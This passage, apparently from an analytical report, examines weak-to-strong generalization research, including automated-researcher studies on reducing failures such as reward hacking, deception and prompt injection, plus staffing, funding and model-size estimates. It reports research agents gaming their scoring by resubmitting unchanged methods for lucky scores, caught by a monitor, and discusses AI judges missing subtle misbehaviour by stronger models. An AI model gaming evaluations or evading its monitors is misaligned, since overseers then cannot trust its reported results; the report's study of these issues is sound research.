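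Anthropic hoped that weak-to-strong supervision could itself solve this. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train other agents on vague tasks, such as planning a research project, from imperfect human judgments. The argument is sound, and the Superalignment team studied the problem for the same reason. But the plan requires a method that transfers to tasks nobody can score, and the failure on Sonnet 4 suggests that the agents had not yet found one.

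### Ten alignment failures

The sequel, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used a different task. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models, with between 2 and 7 billion parameters, to behave better, as measured by public benchmarks.

Each group of five agents worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or had the small model imitate a more capable one. Most methods therefore trained the model on its own outputs, an approach somewhat like unsupervised elicitation.

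The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If a method fails to improve even one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

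| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating what the model knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Accepting disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | 57% |
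| Power seeking | Grabbing unneeded advantages | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

These percentages are not comparable with the PGR because their upper limit is a perfect score, which a small model may be unable to reach even with ideal training.

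For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen partly for their results on that benchmark also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They mostly worked in conversations run by Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge rates the answers. This is better evidence of transfer than the April study provided, though the models were still fairly small.

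The fixes reduced the models' other abilities more than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic wrote that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities", but in the appendix to the full report, Chen and colleagues showed that scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten methods, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Their check could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so they said it ruled out a collapse but did not prove that nothing had changed. Another version of the paper has the more careful title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* and claims only that the methods "largely" preserved general capability.

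A second monitor, which read the records of the agents' work afterwards, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warned that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues used a broader human baseline this time. They collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, which took them 6.4 hours on average.

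The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for a typical failure and reported the best. Picking the highest of many imprecise scores also inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a typical error of 3 points, the top-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues pointed out both problems and did not treat the result as a direct comparison.

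On deception, the agents outperformed people, but by a much smaller margin when the best method from each side is compared. Anthropic emphasized that agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The first figure averages the agents' best results over several runs, while the second averages all the human ideas, good and bad. Anthropic also stated that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 60% to 70%.

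The sequel did not confirm the April finding about starting directions. Agents that started with one of the human ideas in 30 runs did about as well as agents that chose their own in another 30. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, and the variety of methods had no clear relation to the scores. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same published technique.

A likely reason is that these failures already had good remedies in the literature, which all the agents had read, so there was less to gain from searching widely. The agents had also started from vague directions in April, whereas in August they started from specific ideas that they had to implement first. Specific ideas had worked badly in April too.

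### A weaker model training a stronger one

In all of these experiments, the agents were far more capable than the models they trained. In the last experiment of the August study, the agent was slightly less capable than the model it trained. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, and the Opus version scored 158.

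Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together and could create training data but not invent training methods. Petri scored the results, and the researchers rejected any solution that made any failure significantly worse, led the model to refuse harmless requests more often or made it more aware of being tested. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

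The winning solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. Chen and colleagues compared this with two published training pipelines for open models, which used roughly 125 and 580 times as many. Anthropic claimed that its own production procedure used about 15,000 times as many. Neither comparison shows that most alignment training is wasted, because production training has to deal with many problems besides these ten, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive the extensive reinforcement learning that commercial models go through.

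This is arguably weak-to-strong supervision, because a weaker model directed the training of a stronger one, the stronger one improved, and the definition of the wider problem allows any method. The approach is also much closer to what a company would do in practice than having a small model label yes-or-no questions.

But Petri's scores, rather than Sonnet 5's own judgment, set the standard for the Opus model. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor's mistakes enter the training signal, whereas here Petri would give a low score if Sonnet 5 proposed poor training data. Sonnet 5 was more like an engineer with a reliable test than a supervisor who cannot tell good work from bad. The two models were also nearly equal in ability, and people already knew how to recognise the failures.

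The weak supervisor here, if there is one, is whatever does the scoring. In the study's main experiments, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both ran the Petri conversations and judged them, following instructions that people had written. If such a judge misses subtle misbehaviour by a stronger model, training will favour misbehaviour the judge can't detect. Chen and colleagues had argued that their kind of research was comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided what worked. In the retitled version, they replaced that phrase with a reference to benchmarks and evaluations chosen in advance. The change is sensible, since people choose the benchmarks and AI models grade many of the answers.

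In a stricter experiment, Sonnet 5 would choose the training data using only its own assessment of the Opus model's answers, and the researchers would withhold the audit scores until the end. They could then compare the result with a model trained with full access to the scores, and repeat the experiment with progressively weaker supervisors. That would measure how much a stronger model can gain from a weaker one's judgment, which the August study did not test.

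## Late 2026: how many people and how much money stand behind the work

The stricter version of the Sonnet 5 experiment would need researchers who have time for it and access to strong models. Weak-to-strong generalization has become a popular subject for academic papers, but few people seem to work on it as a safety problem, and hardly anyone has published how much they spend on it.

### Papers and citations

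The founding paper, by Burns and colleagues, attracted attention quickly. ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gave it an oral presentation in 2024, which most accepted papers do not get. AMiner, an index of scholarly work, counted 267 citations of it. The count is undated but can't be from before 2024, because AMiner gives ICML 2024 as the venue. The total by December 2026 is probably a good deal higher.

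Major conferences have since accepted other papers with "weak-to-strong" in the title. NeurIPS accepted two theory papers in 2024, one by Charikar and colleagues on the misfit inequality and one by Lang and colleagues on a neighbour-based theory. ICLR accepted at least three papers in 2025. Two are *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* by Wu and Sahai (2025) and *Weak-to-strong generalization through the data-centric lens* by Shin, Cooper and Sala (2025). The third is the transfer-learning theory by Somerstep and colleagues, which is listed as an ICLR paper in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers.

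In 2025, ICML published Dong and colleagues' theory about teachers and students that err in different directions, and another theory paper, *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue et al., 2025). In 2026, ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, accepted *Generalizing Trust* (Sun, Pawelczyk et al., 2026), a paper on trustworthiness. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding et al., 2026), on combining several models, appeared in ACL's Findings volume, which is separate from the main proceedings. That makes nine papers after the founding one, and a full search would certainly find more.

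These numbers overstate the amount of safety research, because six of the nine papers are mainly theory. Charikar and colleagues began with the problem of people supervising near-superhuman models, but a theorem motivated by that problem can have little to do with it. To reach their result, Wu and Sahai proved a bound on how likely the largest of many correlated random numbers is to be unusually small. They noted that the bound "may be of independent interest", though it would mostly interest statisticians.

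The term also covers work on cheaper training. Labels from a small model cost less than labels from people, so a company might want a student that improves on the small model's labels even for tasks people can judge well. Guo and colleagues' image classifiers are an example, since many of the students learned from both correct and weak labels.

Some of the theory is still useful for safety. Xue et al. derived a measure from the weak and strong models' internal representations that predicts how weak-to-strong performance will vary, without using correct labels. They tested it on molecular predictions and on five language tasks with 52 language models. Burns and colleagues had left open the question of how to judge a student when nobody has the correct answers, and the measure partly answers it. It predicts trends, so it could help someone choose between pairings of supervisor and student,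 but it can't show that a particular student is right.

Wu and Sahai also found that when there are more than two possible answers, training on the supervisor's raw scores for every option, where available, works better than training on its single choice. With human supervisors, the nearest equivalent would be to ask them how plausible they find each answer, which costs little to try.

### Estimates of the number of people

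The Shallow Review, an annual catalogue of technical AI safety research, has the best public estimates of staffing. It gives them in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

| Edition | Entry | Full-time equivalents | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI's Superalignment team, all projects | "30?" | Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Burns |
| 2024 | Weak-to-strong generalization | 10–50 | Leike, Burns, Belrose, Kenton, Siegel, Kramár, Goodman, Shah |
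| 2025 | Weak-to-strong generalization | 2–20 | Engels, Belrose, Baek |

The first edition, with an editorial by Gavin, had no separate entry for weak-to-strong generalization, a term OpenAI introduced only that December. The figure of 30 covers everything the Superalignment team did, so it can't serve as a baseline for the later two figures.

The ranges for 2024 and 2025 overlap, and a steady 15 people would fit both, so the apparently steep drop may not be real. But only one person, Nora Belrose, who worked at EleutherAI, is named in both entries. Leike and Burns, by then at Anthropic, are missing from the 2025 entry, as are all the researchers from Google DeepMind.

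Five of the eight people named in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) had co-written DeepMind's study of weak judges, which belongs to scalable oversight and did not train student models. In 2025, Arb Research named Joshua Engels and David Baek, who had co-written estimates of how oversight fails as the capability gap widens. That work did not train student models either. Part of the apparent decline may therefore come from one group of DeepMind authors no longer being listed, and both estimates probably include people who have never run a weak-to-strong experiment.

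The estimates also leave people out. The 2025 edition covers the year to the end of November 2025. Anthropic published Internal Coherence Maximization in that period, but the paper is not among the four under the weak-to-strong heading, and its lead author, Jiaxin Wen, appears under synthetic data for alignment. Neither year's weak-to-strong entry includes any of the seven conference papers from 2024 and 2025 that followed the founding one. Some may have circulated too early for the relevant edition, but the compilers were also looking for safety research and may not have counted the theory as safety work.

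Searching for papers by title would not solve the problem. None of the five papers in the 2024 entry has "weak-to-strong" in its title, not even Hase and colleagues' work on easy questions. Two of the four papers in the 2025 entry do.

The compilers acknowledged that these estimates are rough. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and used only public information, and Gavin expected the 2023 edition to contain more than ten inaccurate claims. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* mistakenly keeps a separate entry for OpenAI's Superalignment work, with another 10 to 50 full-time equivalents and Leike's name first, months after OpenAI had closed the team and he had joined Anthropic. Anyone adding up the entries would count him twice.

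Comparisons within one edition are safer, because every heading was compiled with the same haste. In 2025, reverse-engineering neural networks had an estimated 100 to 200 full-time equivalents and 33 papers. Chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI's current main bet, had an estimated 10 to 100 full-time equivalents and 17 papers. Weak-to-strong generalization had four papers. Even with a generous allowance for Anthropic and the theorists, probably no more than a few dozen people work on the subject full time.

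Headcounts are also less informative than they used to be. The agents in the April 2026 study did 20 forty-hour weeks of work in five days. If Anthropic is right that the bottleneck is now designing sound evaluations, a few people could run far more experiments than in 2023, but they would also have to be good at spotting misleading scores.

### Funding since 2024

In the 2023 edition, Gavin put the Superalignment team's resources at roughly $100 million "of compute alone", based on OpenAI's promise of 20% of the compute it had secured. If the team received only 1% to 2%, as the New Yorker reported, the same valuation gives $5 million to $10 million, assuming both percentages refer to the same stock of chips, which is uncertain. On these figures, most of the resources the field lost when the team closed had been promised but never delivered.

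Public information about what replaced it is hard to find. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists publicly announced funding for weak-to-strong generalization in 2023 and 2024 as "N/A". It names the AI companies and EleutherAI's backers as the funders. The companies do not publish what they spend on individual research topics.

EleutherAI's announced funding was about $2.6 million over the two years, from donors including Open Philanthropy, Mozilla and several computing companies. That money also paid for its research on interpretability and on detecting anomalies inside models, so only a fraction can have gone to weak-to-strong experiments. By comparison, the compilers found about $6.4 million and nine full-time equivalents for AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

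The 2025 entry lists the same two groups of funders. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, is listed as a funder under many of the other headings that year, but appears under this one only indirectly, through EleutherAI. It could still have funded such projects, since a grant for scalable oversight or elicitation could easily pay for one.

OpenAI is the best-documented funder of this work, having helped fund the theoretical research by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan and by Somerstep and colleagues. Its later $7.5 million for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project went to independent alignment research in general, so it can't be counted as funding for weak-to-strong generalization.

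As a very rough estimate, the 2 to 20 full-time equivalents cost between $400,000 and $4 million a year. This assumes that each researcher costs $200,000 a year including computing, a figure that doesn't come from any funder. The estimate excludes Anthropic, which may well spend more than everyone else combined.

Small experiments do not need much more than that. Anthropic's whole April search cost about $18,000, less than the computing and research budget of a student on one of OpenAI's 2023 fellowships. At this scale, people who want to run the experiments are probably scarcer than money. Work on frontier models is different, because a grant of ordinary size does not buy access to an unreleased base model.

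### The size of the models

The main experiments of 2026 used much smaller students than those of 2023.

| Experiment | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Student's size relative to supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2-level model | GPT-4 | up to about 3,000 times |
| EleutherAI, 2024 | Qwen1.5 0.5B | Llama 3 8B | 16 times |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 70B | 35 times |
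| Goel and colleagues, 2025 | 1 to 3 billion parameters | 7 to 9 billion | 2 to 9 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 times |

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, so the first ratio is an estimate from the range of compute across the model family. If GPT-4 had two trillion parameters, as EleutherAI assumed, it was about 500 times the size of the student in Anthropic's main search. Anthropic has far larger models but chose a small student, which let the agents try a great many ideas.

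Parameter counts exaggerate the difference in ability, because small models have improved. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, by the end of that year a model with 8 billion parameters was apparently more capable than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 2020. A university can now work with student models as capable as those that only a large company could have trained a few years ago. But frontier models have improved too, and the original question was about models at and beyond the frontier.

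### What small models can settle

Small models are good for checking whether a proposed mechanism is real. A theory may predict that students gain less when their features overlap with the supervisor's, or that random errors do less harm than systematic ones, and researchers can test either prediction with models that fit on a few chips. They can also repeat the test across dozens of datasets and models, as EleutherAI and Xue et al. did, which matters because many reported gains in the field are a point or two of accuracy.

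They are also good for finding ways a method breaks, because one clear failure is enough to refute a claim that the method always works. For example, naive training recovered less than 2% of the gap on unfamiliar images, which showed without a frontier model that weak supervision can fail badly when the data changes.

A disappointing result on small models doesn't show that a method is useless, though. The confidence loss made little difference with EleutherAI's two models but a large difference when a tiny model supervised GPT-4. A good result is no more reliable, since one of the agents' best methods on Qwen models brought no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4. A cheap precaution is to repeat a result on a somewhat larger model, as Anthropic did in August 2026 with one 4.5 times the size. This catches methods that depend on one particular model, but most of the gap in size between small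 models and frontier models remains untested.

Some of the open questions are specifically about very capable models, such as whether students recover more or less of the gap as they improve. Imitation saliency is partly a question of this kind. Researchers can make copying artificially easy for a small model, but only tests on the most capable models can show how well those models predict human mistakes and whether they copy them.

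Experiments with human supervisors fall somewhere in between. The student has to be better than people at the task, which usually means using a frontier model, though there are exceptions, such as Wen and colleagues' task of guessing a blogger's gender. More tasks like this would let outside researchers use real human errors in place of a small model's and check the results against known answers.

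Paid access to a company's model is not enough to answer the remaining questions. Somerstep and colleagues, for example, could fine-tune GPT-4o mini but not change its loss. Outsiders also can't usually start from a frontier base model or use a weakly supervised reward model in a company's full reinforcement learning. Those experiments depend on a few companies being willing to run them or give others access. For instance, an obvious next step for Anthropic would be to try more of the agents' methods on a production model, which nobody outside the company can do.
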